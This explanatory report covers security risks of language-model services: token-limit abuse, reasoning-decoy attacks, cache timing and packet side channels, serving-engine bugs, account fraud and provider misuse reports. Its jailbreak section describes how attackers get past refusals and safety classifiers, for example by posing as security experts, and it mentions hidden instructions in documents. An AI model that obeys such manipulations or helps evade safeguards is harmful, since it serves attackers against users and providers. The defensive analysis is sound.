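Token limits are hard to enforce because nobody knows how long an answer will be until the model has finished it. The provider can set aside the maximum length from the customer's allowance and return what the model doesn't use, but then a customer who asks for short answers with a high maximum may be turned away unnecessarily. If the provider instead deducts the tokens afterwards, an attacker can start hundreds of requests before their tokens are counted. Counting only input and output tokens also doesn't account for how long a request stays in memory. A better limit would cap the total size of the requests an account has running at once. Ranganathan and colleagues recommend a similar cap on tokens that are waiting for processing.

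The counting software can also have faults. *FailureAtlas* lists rate-limit counters that never recover after an error and cost-tracking software that doesn't count partly completed answers. A counter that never recovers could lock out an honest customer. If a provider doesn't charge for unfinished answers, an attacker could request a long one, cancel it just before the end and start again.

**Limits on the length of answers.** Reducing the maximum answer from 32,000 tokens to 4,000 cuts the most text one request can generate by a factor of eight, but it also cuts off long reports, large programs and the reasoning needed for difficult proofs. Kumar and colleagues warn that a model might use its whole allowance on an attacker's decoy, leaving the user to pay for an incomplete or empty answer. A provider can reduce these problems by setting low limits for anonymous visitors and higher ones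 for customers with a payment history.

**Fair scheduling.** If a server handles requests strictly in order, one account with 1,000 long requests can delay everyone behind it. The server can instead give each account a turn, and let any account use spare capacity until others need it. Legitimate heavy users then wait longer at busy times. This works badly against 10,000 fake accounts, because each one gets a turn. The provider can reserve some machines for customers it knows, but this leaves more chips idle or gives new users slower service.

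**Weaker answers under heavy load.** OWASP recommends keeping part of a service working when it is overloaded, according to SC Media. An online shop might turn off product recommendations and keep the checkout. A model service could send some questions to a smaller model or have the model reason less. Most users would probably prefer that to an error message, but those with difficult questions might get wrong answers without knowing why.

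Kumar and colleagues tested several defences against the OverThink attack and found them largely ineffective or harmful to the model's normal work. A filter can recognise a general-purpose decoy pasted into many pages. Filtering is harder when the attacker has written the decoy to fit the article's subject, because the filter may also remove facts that the user needs. A provider can still limit the loss from a successful decoy by stopping the model after a certain number of reasoning tokens.

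As with stolen keys, a spending cap limits the customer's bill but lets an attacker take the customer's programs offline by using it up. Customers have to decide whether an hour offline would hurt more than the extra charges. A hospital and a hobbyist would reasonably choose differently, so one cap for all customers would be a mistake. Alerts set well below the cap give people time to find the source of the traffic.

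Denial-of-wallet attacks and attacks that use resource-intensive requests have much the same remedies on a language-model service as on other web sites. Sites without models have faced both, and their owners already knew how to charge for a query according to the resources it uses. A model provider has to apply that method to tokens, memory and time, and for every customer, because almost any request to a model can use a lot of them.

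## Can customers sharing a model server see each other's data?

Customers who share a model server cannot normally read each other's conversations, but they have sometimes been able to learn something about them. Researchers found that response times on several commercial services revealed whether another customer had recently sent the same text. Serving software also has bugs that let one customer's request affect another's answer, though almost all the evidence for these so far comes from laboratories.

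Customer isolation means keeping one customer's data and activity out of reach of others on the same machine. Cloud companies have dealt with it since they began renting out parts of computers. They usually give each customer a virtual machine, a simulated computer whose memory the hardware keeps separate from that of other virtual machines. Virtual machines on the same computer still share parts of the processor, which can create a side channel, where information leaks through the timing, size or another by-product of a computation. In 2012 researchers extracted a secret key from another virtual machine on the same computer by monitoring the processor's cache. Cloud companies can clear shared hardware between customers or sell a customer sole use of a machine.

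A model server separates customers less than virtual machines would, because customers whose requests are processed in the same batch share one program and the GPU memory that holds their key-value caches. The program keeps their data apart only by recording which block of memory belongs to which customer.

### What a fast answer gives away

Many requests begin with the same text because their senders use the same application or template. A serving engine, the program that schedules requests and runs the model, can keep the keys and values for an opening and reuse them when another request starts the same way. *Governing the KV Cache* (2026) describes how the engine cuts the text into blocks and labels each one with a short code, computed from the block's tokens and the previous block's label. Two requests with the same opening get the same labels for it, even if they come from different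 customers.

If customers share this cache, an attacker can send a text, ask for a one-token answer, and measure how long it takes. A fast answer suggests that someone else recently sent a text with the same opening.

The attacker can also guess a text piece by piece. Suppose a template has four blanks, with 50 plausible entries for each. A match up to the end of the first blank confirms that entry, so the attacker can fix it and move on to the next. The whole template then takes at most 4 × 50 = 200 guesses, whereas guessing all four blanks at once could take 50 × 50 × 50 × 50 = 6.25 million. Guessing piece by piece is harder when the server compares text in blocks and the blanks are close together. The free engine vLLM uses blocks of 16 tokens, and if two blanks fall in the same block, the attacker must get both right at once, which can take 2,500 guesses instead of 100.

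In *I Know What You Asked*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) carried out an attack of this kind on their own server. They ran a Llama 2 model on a single GPU using SGLang, an engine that can match text one token at a time. SGLang first served the waiting requests whose openings matched the most cached text, so the researchers could watch the order of the answers instead of timing them. They used a second language model to suggest likely next tokens, and surrounded their guesses with dummy requests. A correct guess came back before the last group of dummies, and wrong guesses came back after it.

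When the attackers knew the template, they recovered on average 99% of what users had filled in. In one request for an exercise and meal plan, 60 guesses revealed the user's sex, age, weight and height. Without any background knowledge, they recovered 81% of the text on average, but some words took many guesses. The token "Frank", in a question about the Frankish Kingdom, took 4,093 guesses, compared with 24 when they had some background knowledge. These counts exclude the dummy requests.

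The tests that measured these costs favoured the attackers, because there was only one other user. In a separate test with more than 200 simulated users, the attackers recovered much shorter texts, because new requests pushed old ones out of the cache. At a large provider, a guess may also go to a different machine from the one that holds the victim's text. Wu and colleagues left attacks on public clouds to future work.

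*Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs* (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes tests of 17 commercial providers in September and October 2024. The researchers used their own accounts as both victim and attacker. The victim's account sent a prompt of 5,000 random letters up to 25 times. The attacker's account then sent a prompt with the same first 95% and measured the delay before the first token. The researchers compared 250 such delays with 250 for completely new prompts, and counted a difference only if chance would produce one that large less than once in 100 million tests.

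Gu and colleagues detected caching at eight providers, and seven of these shared a cache among all customers. OpenAI was one of the seven, but only for a model that turns text into embeddings. The OpenAI and Anthropic chat models they tested shared caches only within a customer's organisation, as the companies' documentation said. After they reported the results, at least five providers made changes, such as ending sharing between organisations or correcting their documentation.

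Gu and colleagues could not find a practical way to steal prompts through the leak, because they could not reliably detect one additional cached token and a single mistake ruins every later guess. Repeating a measurement doesn't help much, because the attacker's first attempt puts the guess into the cache. Their audit shows that real services had the weakness, but not that anyone used it to read a customer's prompt.

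### Separate caches and their price

A provider can close this leak by mixing a secret value for each customer, called a salt, into the first block's label. The same text then gets different labels for different customers, so one customer's requests can't reuse another's cached work. *Where the Savings Go* (Sun and Xiao, 2026) reports that commercial services now limit each cache to a single organisation, workspace or account.

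The efficiency lost by separating customers' caches depends on what customers send. *CachePrune* (2026) warns that separation removes most of the efficiency gained from caching, while Gu and colleagues expect much of the gain to survive because requests from strangers rarely begin with the same long text. Requests sent through the same public coding agent do, because the agent puts the same instructions and tool descriptions before each one. A provider can reduce the loss by sharing only opening text that contains nothing private. *Selective KV-Cache Sharing to Mitigate Timing Side-Channels in LLM Inference* (2025) describes a system that shares text it classifies as harmless, so its privacy depends on those classifications. The system handles up to 2.66 times as many requests as systems with stricter separation.

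Other researchers have tried to keep one cache for everyone and hide the speed-up, for example by delaying the fast answers. Sun and Xiao show that this fails because when the engine skips work on one request, every request waiting behind it also finishes sooner. An attacker can therefore send a guess followed by a group of tiny requests and time those instead. In one test, a match of 1,024 tokens made all 16 requests behind the guess finish 68 or 69 milliseconds earlier.

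Sun and Xiao tested this on a vLLM server that was also handling replayed real traffic at up to half its capacity. With one guess, they could tell almost perfectly whether a text of 256 tokens or more was in the cache. To hide the timing difference with random delays, the provider would have had to add an average of 0.15 to 4.9 seconds to every answer, depending on the attack. Doudali and colleagues (2026) proposed CacheSolidarity, which flags a block after one customer matches another's text and cuts later matches short, but Sun and Xiao could read the flags too.

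Their attack tests whether someone sent a particular text, and does not reconstruct an unknown one. If only one candidate in 1,000 were in the cache, their measured limit on false alarms would guarantee only that at least 14% of positive results were correct. They also did not attack a commercial service. It is harder to dispute their broader argument that any speedup one customer gets from another's text reveals information about that text. A provider that wants no leakage can keep the savings for itself or give them up, but it cannot pass them on to unrelated customers.

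Separate caches work only if the provider can tell customers apart. Many people reach a model through a relay, a company that forwards its customers' requests and pays the provider's bill. *KeyPooling* (2026), an earlier paper by Sun, Xiao and others, explains that a relay that sends every request under one identity puts its customers back into one cache. Sun and Xiao say they have seen relays do this. They recommend that providers accept a separate label for each end user, which only the relay can supply.

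Cloud companies have faced a similar problem. VMware's software used to save memory by letting virtual machines share identical pages, until researchers showed that the sharing could leak information. In 2014 VMware decided to turn off sharing between different machines by default. Separating customers in this way also works for model caches, once relays pass on their customers' identities. Cache timing is therefore an existing cloud security risk that takes a different form in model services.

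### Reading a chat by its packets

Someone without an account can also learn about a chat by recording the encrypted packets that travel between the user and the service. The operator of a café's Wi-Fi, an internet provider or a government can do this. Encryption hides the words, but usually not the length of each packet or when it arrives. If a service sends every token separately, the packet lengths reveal how long each token is. An answer that begins "You may have diabetes" might appear as lengths of 3, 4, 5 and 9 characters, counting the spaces.

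In 2024 Roy Weiss and colleagues trained a language model to turn such sequences of lengths back into sentences. They reconstructed 29% of an assistant's answers accurately and inferred the topic of 55%. This was easier because chat answers are predictable, especially in their first sentences. OpenAI and Cloudflare responded by adding padding, meaningless extra characters that disguise a token's length.

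Microsoft researchers showed in November 2025 that an observer could learn the topic of a conversation without recovering any words. In an attack they called Whisper Leak, they trained classifiers on the sizes and timing of packets from 28 models. The classifiers had to distinguish 100 ways of asking about the legality of money laundering from thousands of unrelated questions. The researchers estimated that, if only one conversation in 10,000 were on that topic, they could set the classifiers for many of the models strictly enough to raise no false alarms and still catch at least one in twenty of those conversations.

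Someone watching a whole country's traffic would need that strictness, because even a 1% false-alarm rate would wrongly flag about 100 conversations for each one on the target topic. But the experiment used one topic and questions written by the researchers, and real users would ask in more varied ways. OpenAI, Microsoft, Mistral and xAI added protection after the researchers told them about the attack. The researchers tested padding, grouping tokens and sending fake packets. Each weakened the attack but didn't stop it completely.

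Web security researchers studied this problem long before chatbots. In 2010 Shuo Chen and colleagues found that packet sizes could reveal the choices people made on health and tax sites, and the letters they typed into a search box that offered suggestions. Two years later Kevin Dyer and colleagues examined nine ways of disguising web traffic and found that an observer could still often identify the page. An observer can visit every page of an ordinary site beforehand and record its traffic pattern. This isn't possible with a model, which writes a new answer each time, but a long streamed answer gives the observer hundreds of measurements from which to infer the topic.

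Padding uses less bandwidth on a chat service than on most sites. A 500-token answer takes up about 2 kB. If the provider pads every token to 64 bytes, the answer grows to 32 kB, which is still smaller than many photographs. This hides the length of each token, but the timing and number of tokens remain visible. If the model writes 50 tokens a second, sending them in groups twice a second means an observer sees 20 packets instead of 500, though the display becomes slightly jerky. The provider can therefore adapt existing defences against traffic analysis with modest overhead, so this risk, too, is similar to the one other web sites face, though the details differ.

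### Bugs in the serving engine

The attacks described so far can succeed even when the software works as intended. A bug in the engine can directly break the separation between customers.

Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Continuous Discovery of Vulnerabilities in LLM Serving Systems with Fuzzing*, searched for such bugs in vLLM and SGLang. A fuzzer tests a program by trying large numbers of varied inputs and checking for failures. Most fuzzers vary one input at a time, which would miss faults that appear only when requests overlap. Their tool, GRIEF, varies which requests arrive, when they arrive, and which ones the sender cancels. When something looks wrong, GRIEF replays the same schedule of requests under controlled conditions. It also checks whether a changed answer was nearly as likely as the original, since a model's answers sometimes vary for harmless reasons.

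After eight hours on each engine, the tool had found 15 potential vulnerabilities, of which the engines' developers confirmed 10. Zhao and colleagues sort 13 of them by type:

| Type of failure | Found | Confirmed by developers | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrupted state or broken isolation | 7 | 7 | One request changes another customer's answer |
| Severe slowdown | 4 | 2 | One client almost completely stops eight others |
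| Crash or hang | 2 | 1 | Valid requests shut down the engine when they arrive together |

One of the corrupted answers was to a school arithmetic problem. A mother receives 24 baby outfits from a friend, 48 at a party and 15 from her own mother, which makes 87. When an attacker's request ran at the same time, the model left out the 24 and answered 63 in all ten trials. The server reported no error, and a user would have had no reason to suspect one.

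The corrupted answers did not contain the attacker's text, and they stayed exactly the same when Zhao and colleagues replaced the attacker's prompt with two unrelated ones. The bug seems to have altered the victim's cached data without copying anyone's text into it. An attacker could use it to damage another customer's work, but could not read that work, choose the victim or choose the wrong answer. The researchers ran all the tests on their own servers, so the results do not show whether a commercial provider had the same faults.

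A database can also mix up customers' records when requests overlap. In both cases programmers fix the bug and install the new version, but the bug is harder to find in a model server. A shop can check that an invoice belongs to the right customer, whereas a fluent wrong answer looks like an ordinary model mistake. Providers therefore need tests that compare the results of running the same request alone and alongside others, as GRIEF does.

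Other flaws let an attacker run commands on the server. One of them, CVE-2025-24357, allowed a doctored model file to run code when vLLM loaded it. *Here is a GIFT* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows what an intruder could do next. The researchers used the flaw to replace the function that looks up a request's cached data with one that always returned the first request's data. Two imaginary users, Alice and Bob, then greeted the model at the same moment, and both received the reply "Hello, Alice!" The model had generated Bob's reply from Alice's cached data, without the intruder copying any data out of the GPU.

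A provider that loads only its own models faces little risk from doctored model files, but attackers may reach the engine in other ways. In November 2025 vLLM's developers disclosed CVE-2025-62164, a flaw in how the engine handled prompts sent as embeddings instead of text. Anyone allowed to send such a prompt could crash the server and perhaps run code on it. The same month, the security firm Oligo reported that several engines, including vLLM, SGLang and Nvidia's TensorRT-LLM, had used the same unsafe method of unpacking messages between machines, because programmers had copied the faulty code from one project to another.

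Shi and colleagues count 31 publicly identified vulnerabilities in vLLM. The number reflects how much attention researchers give this popular free program as well as the program's quality, and outsiders cannot make a similar count for a provider's private engine. Web companies have dealt with unsafe file loading and message handling for decades by installing fixes, keeping internal connections off the public network and limiting what each program may reach. These measures work just as well for model servers, so flaws that let an attacker run code pose the same risk there as on any large web site.

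### Memory left behind on a GPU

A chip can also leak data between programs. In January 2024 the security firm Trail of Bits described LeftoverLocals, a flaw in some GPUs from AMD, Apple, Qualcomm and Imagination. These chips did not clear a small, fast working memory before another program used it. On one AMD card, a spying program could collect about 181 MB of leftover data while a small language model answered one question, enough to reconstruct the answer.

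Most public chat customers could not have used this flaw. An attacker had to run their own program on the same GPU, whereas a chat customer can only send text to a program the provider has chosen. Trail of Bits also found no such leak on the Nvidia chips it tested. The danger was greater for companies that rent out GPUs and for models on people's own computers. Operating systems have long cleared ordinary memory before giving it to another program, and clearing GPU memory in the same way fixes this leak.

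### Tracking whose data is on the chip

Shi and colleagues accept that large engines will always have bugs, and try to protect customers even when an intruder controls the engine. Their system, GIFT, gives each user a separate encryption key. The user's device splits the prompt into tokens and encrypts them, and the engine schedules the request but can't read it. A much smaller program, the monitor, controls the GPU and decrypts the tokens just before the GPU processes them.

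The monitor also keeps a record of who owns each piece of GPU memory. Before each GPU operation, it applies a rule that Shi and colleagues worked out in advance for that type of operation. If the operation would combine two users' data, the monitor blocks it. In the Alice and Bob attack, it would have stopped the engine from using Alice's cached data to compute Bob's answer. The checks run on the ordinary processor while the GPU is busy with earlier work, so they add little delay.

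In tests on vLLM and another engine, GIFT reduced the number of requests a server could handle by up to 4.1%. To make up for a 4.1% loss, a provider with 1,000 fully used machines would need about 43 more. A second version adds confidential computing, in which the hardware protects data in use even from the machine's own operating system. This version reduced capacity by up to 10.7%, which would require about 120 more machines per 1,000. Confidential computing alone would not have protected Alice, because the faulty engine would have run inside the protected area with access to everyone's data.

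The overhead seems reasonable for hospitals or banks, but GIFT would be hard to fit to a public chat service because it assumes that the serving software never needs to read the text. A chat provider screens messages for abuse and saves conversations, so other parts of its system would still hold readable copies. The Redis bug that showed ChatGPT users each other's chat titles in 2023 was in one of those parts. GIFT also isn't designed to stop side channels or guarantee correct answers, so a provider would still need separate caches, padding and tests like GRIEF's.

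### When a chatbot shows someone else's file

Users sometimes report that a chatbot has shown them a stranger's information. These reports are difficult to judge because a model can invent a convincing medical record with a name, dates and test results. When an online shop displays an unfamiliar invoice, by contrast, the invoice almost certainly came from the shop's database.

In *URGENT*, Adam Uzonyi (2026), an independent security researcher, reports that ChatGPT showed him what looked like another person's health information during normal use. He reported it through Bugcrowd, a company that runs reward programmes for people who find security flaws. The reviewers closed the report because they could not reproduce the problem, but reopened it after OpenAI's review found a technical fault that occurred only in narrow conditions. OpenAI fixed the fault and paid him $2,000, and the report received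 the highest priority rating.

Uzonyi writes that OpenAI confirmed the data was real and belonged to another user, but according to the same page, OpenAI did not confirm this, or even that the text contained personal information. The reward and the repair are good evidence of a real fault, but they do not establish that a patient's file reached a stranger. Uzonyi suggests two possible causes: a mix-up in a shared cache, or a file search that failed to check which account owned a document. He could not test either because he had no access to OpenAI's systems. A file search failure would be the same kind of mistake that exposed prompts at Meta, and would not involve the model server.

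When a user reports seeing what appears to be another customer's data, the provider can search its stored files and conversations for the text. A long exact match in another customer's account would be strong evidence of a leak. If there is no match, the model may have invented the text or repeated it from a web page or its training data, but the original file could also have been deleted. Neither the user nor a reviewer who only retries the prompt can do this search.

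## Is abuse of the service like spam and fraud?

Many people harm a model service without breaking into it, by opening one account or many and using the service in ways the provider forbids. When they cheat the business, for example with stolen cards, the provider has much the same problem as any large online service. Misuse of the model's answers is less familiar, because the provider's own system writes the scams or propaganda. Mail companies and social networks also police such material, but their users usually supply it.

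### Fake accounts, free trials and closed countries

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (May 2026) describes people who register accounts automatically, use up each free trial and move on to the next. They reach the models through intermediary software that hides their identity and bypasses usage limits. Some of this access is sold. In February, the group had described underground services that posed as independent models but ran on jailbroken commercial ones.

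Creating fake accounts to resell their free use can be profitable. Suppose, for illustration, that a new account comes with $5 of free use and a fake one costs 50 cents to create. Someone who resells the free use at half price makes $2 an account, or $20,000 from 10,000 accounts, while the provider gives away $50,000 of computing at its normal prices. A phone check that raises the cost of a fake account to $3 would make the reselling unprofitable, but it would also require honest users to give the provider a phone number.

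Large language-model services face the same fake accounts, farmed trials and payment fraud as other online services. Heroku, which runs other people's web applications, ended its free plans in 2022, partly because of fraud and abuse. A shop may notice that a card is stolen before it ships the parcel, but a model provider delivers within seconds, and the bank takes the money back when the card's owner disputes the charge. Sellers of cloud computing and game credits have the same difficulty, so they keep a new customer's limits low until some payments have cleared.

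Providers also try to block users from whole countries. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two groups of accounts, probably run from China, where OpenAI does not allow access. Their users connected through VPNs, which make traffic appear to come from somewhere else. They wrote their prompts in Simplified Chinese, but that is a poor reason to ban anyone, since people in Singapore and California also write it. Streaming companies have tried for years to block VPN users, with mixed success. Model providers use similar checks and can expect similar results, so this risk, too, is the same as for other large web sites.

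Some people open accounts in bulk to copy the model. The News International's *ChatGPT under attack?* (2026) reports that OpenAI linked more than 15,000 accounts to one such campaign.

### What a count of bans can tell us

Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts between January and June 2026, or about 63,000 a day, according to its *System Trust and Reporting* (2026). The company does not break the total down by reason. Its grounds for a ban include breaches of its commercial terms and use from an unsupported country, so an outsider cannot tell how many of the accounts were used for scams and how many were banned only because of the user's location.

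Banned users filed 398,000 appeals, and Anthropic reversed 42,000 bans. If those were the only mistakes, fewer than 0.4% of bans were mistaken. If the users who didn't appeal would have won as often as those who did, about 1.2 million bans were mistaken. The true figure is probably in between, because people who register accounts by script seldom appeal, but some honest users may not appeal either.

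Meta acted against about one billion fake Facebook accounts in the first quarter of 2025 alone, almost 90 times Anthropic's six-month total of 11.4 million. These totals are poor evidence of which company has the worse problem, because Facebook has about three billion users and the count depends on how many false sign-ups a company stops before an account exists. Meta also publishes a more useful figure, an estimate from a sample of active accounts that about 3% of Facebook's monthly users were fake. Anthropic gives no such estimate with its total, so the 11.4 million could be nearly all the abusive accounts on its service or a tenth of them.

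Hash matching, which social networks have used for years, works the same way on a chat service, and works well. It compares an uploaded file's digital fingerprint with those of known illegal images. According to Anthropic's page, the company made 15,079 reports to the American clearing house for child sexual abuse material in the same six months, and 84% of them came from hash matching. The method cannot recognise new material, which is the kind a model produces.

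### What people do with the answers

The providers' threat reports describe what some banned users were doing. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026 in seven areas: cyber operations, influence operations, surveillance, scams and fraud, biological misuse, conventional weapons and distillation. One group, whose methods fit Russian state espionage, targeted more than 20 organisations, mainly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. Its AI agents checked whether security products detected its malware and rewrote the malware until the products no longer detected it.

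OpenAI's recent reports are mostly about propaganda and scams. Its *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* (October 2026) names a Russian operation "Dark Clark" and an Iranian one "Bogus Bylines". Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks*, gives the details. The Russian group seems to have controlled a think tank in Latin America whose employees did not know whom they worked for. During protests in Bolivia in May, it released a fake recording in which a water company employee said the government was about to cut off La Paz, and the government had to deny it. The Iranian operation invented at least seven journalists and placed almost 100 articles in about a dozen outlets.

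OpenAI rates the impact of such campaigns from 1 to 6 and gave these a 5 and a 4. Few earlier campaigns had scored above 2. The two Chinese campaigns from June got a 1. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes another false think tank, exposed in August, that reached only small audiences. Even the Iranian articles often drew few comments, so a 4 seems to mean that the campaign fooled editors, not necessarily that it persuaded readers.

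The scams are of kinds that email providers already see. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a fake dating agency, run from Cambodia, that targeted young men in Indonesia. Its operators wrote some prompts by hand and used an automated chatbot for other conversations. Romance fraud used to need a person to write to each victim, and a chatbot removes that limit.

The companies disagree about how much models help attackers. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (October 2025) said that its adversaries "bolt AI onto old playbooks" to work faster and did not get new offensive abilities from its models. Anthropic wrote in September 2026 that sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers. In November, Google Threat Intelligence Group described a move from simple prompting to autonomous groups of agents. The year between the first statement and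 the later two probably explains part of the difference. The methods in Anthropic's cases are still mostly old ones, such as phishing and stolen passwords, but one person can now do what used to take a skilled team, which is a serious change for a provider.

### How providers find misuse, and what they miss

A model provider may see the office work behind the posts that a social network sees. The Russian operators used ChatGPT to write reports about wages, hiring and dismissals, which led OpenAI to conclude that their group ran the think tank. One of the Chinese groups used ChatGPT to polish a report on how to keep its Facebook accounts from being detected.

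On the other hand, the provider usually cannot see what happens to the text afterwards. When a victim reads the scam on WhatsApp, OpenAI receives no spam report. Providers therefore depend on other companies. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes how a lead from WhatsApp started an investigation of another Cambodian group. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* lists outside partners and public sources alongside the company's own detection tools.

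Each provider also sees only its own part of an operation. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that some groups use different companies' models at different stages. Google's May report describes criminals who planned to use a previously unknown flaw to get past two-factor login on many systems. The attack code had textbook-style comments and an invented severity score, and Google was confident that an AI model had helped write it, but did not believe the model was Gemini. Google's account monitoring would not have revealed that case. If the criminals had run a downloaded model on their own machines, no provider could have seen it.

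The published cases are also a selection. Anthropic studied 832 accounts that it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, chosen because they had enough detail to analyse. Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026), a law firm's summary, says that 67.3% of them, or about 560, used AI for attack tools such as malware. That figure leaves out careful attackers who left little trace and clumsy ones whom Anthropic banned too early to learn much about. Anthropic warns that the September cases "aren't typical misuse".

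The reports are good evidence that particular kinds of misuse happen and of how people carry them out. We cannot tell from them how common misuse is or whether it is growing, because a company that improves its detection will ban more people even if misuse falls.

### Why most alarms are false

Detection is hard mainly because misuse is rare. As a hypothetical example, suppose users send a billion messages a day and one in 100,000 is misuse. Suppose also that a filter catches 99% of the misuse and wrongly flags 0.1% of everything else.

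| | Messages a day | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse | 10,000 | 9,900 |
| Honest use | 999,990,000 | 999,990 |
| Total | 1,000,000,000 | 1,009,890 |

Only 9,900 of the 1,009,890 flags are real, or about 1%. If each flag took a minute to review, the provider would need about 2,100 people working eight hours every day, and 99 of every 100 messages they read would come from someone who had done nothing wrong. For half of the flags to be real, the filter could wrongly flag no more than about one legitimate message in 100,000.

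A second filter of the same quality, applied to the flagged messages, would raise the share that are real abuse to about 91% if its mistakes were independent of the first one's. They probably would not be, because both filters are likely to wrongly flag a nurse's question about fatal doses or a security teacher's question about malware for the same reason.

Misuse is also too rare to measure with the sampling method that Meta uses to estimate its fake accounts. A sample of 10,000 Facebook users would contain about 300 fakes, but the same number of messages on the imaginary service would most likely contain no misuse. People would have to read about ten million messages to find 100 cases.

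Fraud teams have faced this problem for decades, because only a tiny share of card payments are fraudulent. But they have two advantages. The bank can text the cardholder to ask about a payment that looks odd. And if it misses a fraud, the cardholder usually complains within weeks, so the bank learns which of its guesses were wrong. Email providers get similar help from people who mark messages as spam.

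Filters, human review and bans work against misuse of a model's answers, as they do against spam and fraud, but a provider has to adapt them. Users request text one piece at a time, without the millions of identical copies that give a spammer away. The text itself often doesn't show whether its use is harmful. A request to find flaws in a router's software could come from its manufacturer or from a spy, and a polite letter asking for a bank transfer is fraud only if the sender is lying about who they are. Asking users about their intentions is unreliable because those who intend harm have reason to lie, and the victim, if there is one, may never learn that a model was involved.

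### Jailbreaks

Jailbreaking a model differs from getting spam past a filter because the model itself writes the prohibited content, whereas a spammer writes his own message. The provider has trained that same model to refuse, so the attacker words requests so that the model will comply. Google reports that hackers often do this by claiming to be security experts.

Refusals are often partial. When a Chinese group asked ChatGPT for personal attacks on the dissident Li Ying, the model declined. When another group asked for the design of a system for monitoring public opinion, the model gave about 500 words of general advice on storing data but no ideas for collecting it.

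Providers now run separate safety filters in addition to relying on the model's own judgement. In January 2026 Anthropic reported that its newer filters, called classifiers, refused only 0.05% of ordinary traffic. At a billion messages a day, that would still mean 500,000 refusals. Testers had spent more than 1,700 hours attacking the classifiers without finding a universal jailbreak, a method that works for almost any forbidden question.

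A month earlier the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, had reported universal jailbreaks for every system it had examined. They were getting much harder to find, though. Between two models released six months apart, the time an expert needed to find one rose from 10 minutes to more than seven hours. That is enough to put off most people from looking, but once an expert has found a jailbreak, others can copy it within a minute.

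Anthropic's September report offers some evidence from real use. Apart from one case of distillation, the company found no misuse of Fable or Mythos, its most capable models, in the cases it covered. It credits the models' safeguards with limiting harmful cyber work. That may well be right, but the attackers could also choose cheaper models, and Anthropic can count only the misuse it notices.

Jailbreaks are new under the test used for the other risks, because they require a model that can be made to break its rules through prompts. The separate classifiers resemble spam filters and have similar weaknesses, but they are a second defence against a fault that mail companies never had. Instructions hidden in a document are a further problem because the user may be the victim.

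### Watching for misuse without keeping everything

A provider can tell honest users from dishonest ones much better if it remembers earlier flags than if it judges each message alone. If the imaginary filter's mistakes are independent, an honest customer who sends 100 messages has almost a 10% chance of at least one false flag, but only about one chance in 6,500 of three or more. The security teacher, however, will still collect flags every week.

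A provider could store flags without storing the text of conversations. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* argues for storing more than flags. The most sophisticated misuse can involve many tasks spread over several sessions and accounts, and a task that looks harmless raises no flag. Stolen logins are also hard to spot unless the provider knows the customer's normal traffic.

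Many businesses had wanted providers not to keep their data. Under a zero-data-retention contract, the provider analyses prompts and answers and then discards them. In June 2026, with Claude Fable 5, Anthropic began requiring business customers to let it keep their data for 30 days. Banks, hospitals and law firms objected because they have rules about who may hold their clients' information. Willing (2026), in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, describes the September change as a retreat under pressure from customers.

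Anthropic's new arrangement, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, divides the work of monitoring between Anthropic and the customer. The customer can store the records in its own cloud account under its own encryption keys. Anthropic's automated systems examine a moving window of that traffic for signs of stolen credentials and of serious misuse, such as attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons. They send any warning to the customer, whose staff investigate, so no Anthropic employee has to read the text. The Stack's *Anthropic's new Mythos and Fable models* notes that monitoring remains compulsory. Anthropic planned to introduce the system in stages from the autumn.

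This looks like a reasonable compromise for a large bank, but Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* notes that the customer now has to staff the queue of alerts. A company with a million messages a day would get about 1,000 false flags and perhaps ten real ones daily from the imaginary filter, though a system that looks for patterns over time should do better.

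Sending warnings to the customer also works best when the culprit is an employee or a thief with the company's API key, because the company will want to know. If the company itself is misusing the model, the warning goes to the suspect. Anthropic can reduce that danger by choosing carefully who is eligible. Until the new system was ready, it gave eligible customers zero data retention on Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. For some months it therefore accepted a gap in monitoring that it had called necessary, presumably because it considered these customers a small risk or did not want to lose them.

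OpenAI announced Private Safety Processing in August 2026. According to Willing, the system is meant to monitor for misuse without retaining prompts and answers.

Private subscribers have no cloud account in which to keep the records and no security team to read the alerts, so these arrangements are of little use to most chatbot users. Stored conversations also give an intruder more to steal, as DeepSeek's open database showed. A mail company has less trouble because its customers want it to keep their mail, which it can then search for abuse. A model provider may have to keep text that the customer would rather have deleted, just so that it can check it later. The standard remedy for abuse still works, but it intrudes more on privacy than it does elsewhere, which is another reason to treat misuse as a risk that language-model services share with other large sites, but in a different form.

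### Identity checks and vetted access

A provider can also rely more on checking who its customers are and less on inspecting their messages. In 2025 OpenAI began to require government identification from some API customers before they could use its most advanced models. Each document can verify only one organisation every 90 days. This makes it harder to farm accounts, since 10,000 accounts would need 10,000 documents.

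For security work, knowing who sent a request can show whether it is legitimate when the text alone doesn't. A request for working attack code is alarming from an anonymous account opened that morning, but normal from a bank's testing team. The filter works the same way for vetted users, but the requests it flags from them are less likely to be harmful. OpenAI started a vetting programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, in February 2026. Anthropic has Project Glasswing, through which companies such as the payments firm FIS test Anthropic's most advanced models against their own systems.

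A criminal may still pass the check. One of the extortionists in Anthropic's September report claimed to have collected rewards of $2,000 and $5,000 for reporting flaws to two of the companies he had broken into. His record would have looked like that of a successful security researcher. Thieves would also target vetted accounts, so these customers need stronger login protection.

Vetting may keep out defenders whom a provider should want to help. Hacktron, the small firm that found the route into OpenAI's code, used models anyone could buy. A large American bank will get through an approval process more easily than a small firm, a student or a volunteer who maintains free software. If these defenders wait months for access while attackers use stolen accounts or downloadable models, the restriction may do more harm than good.

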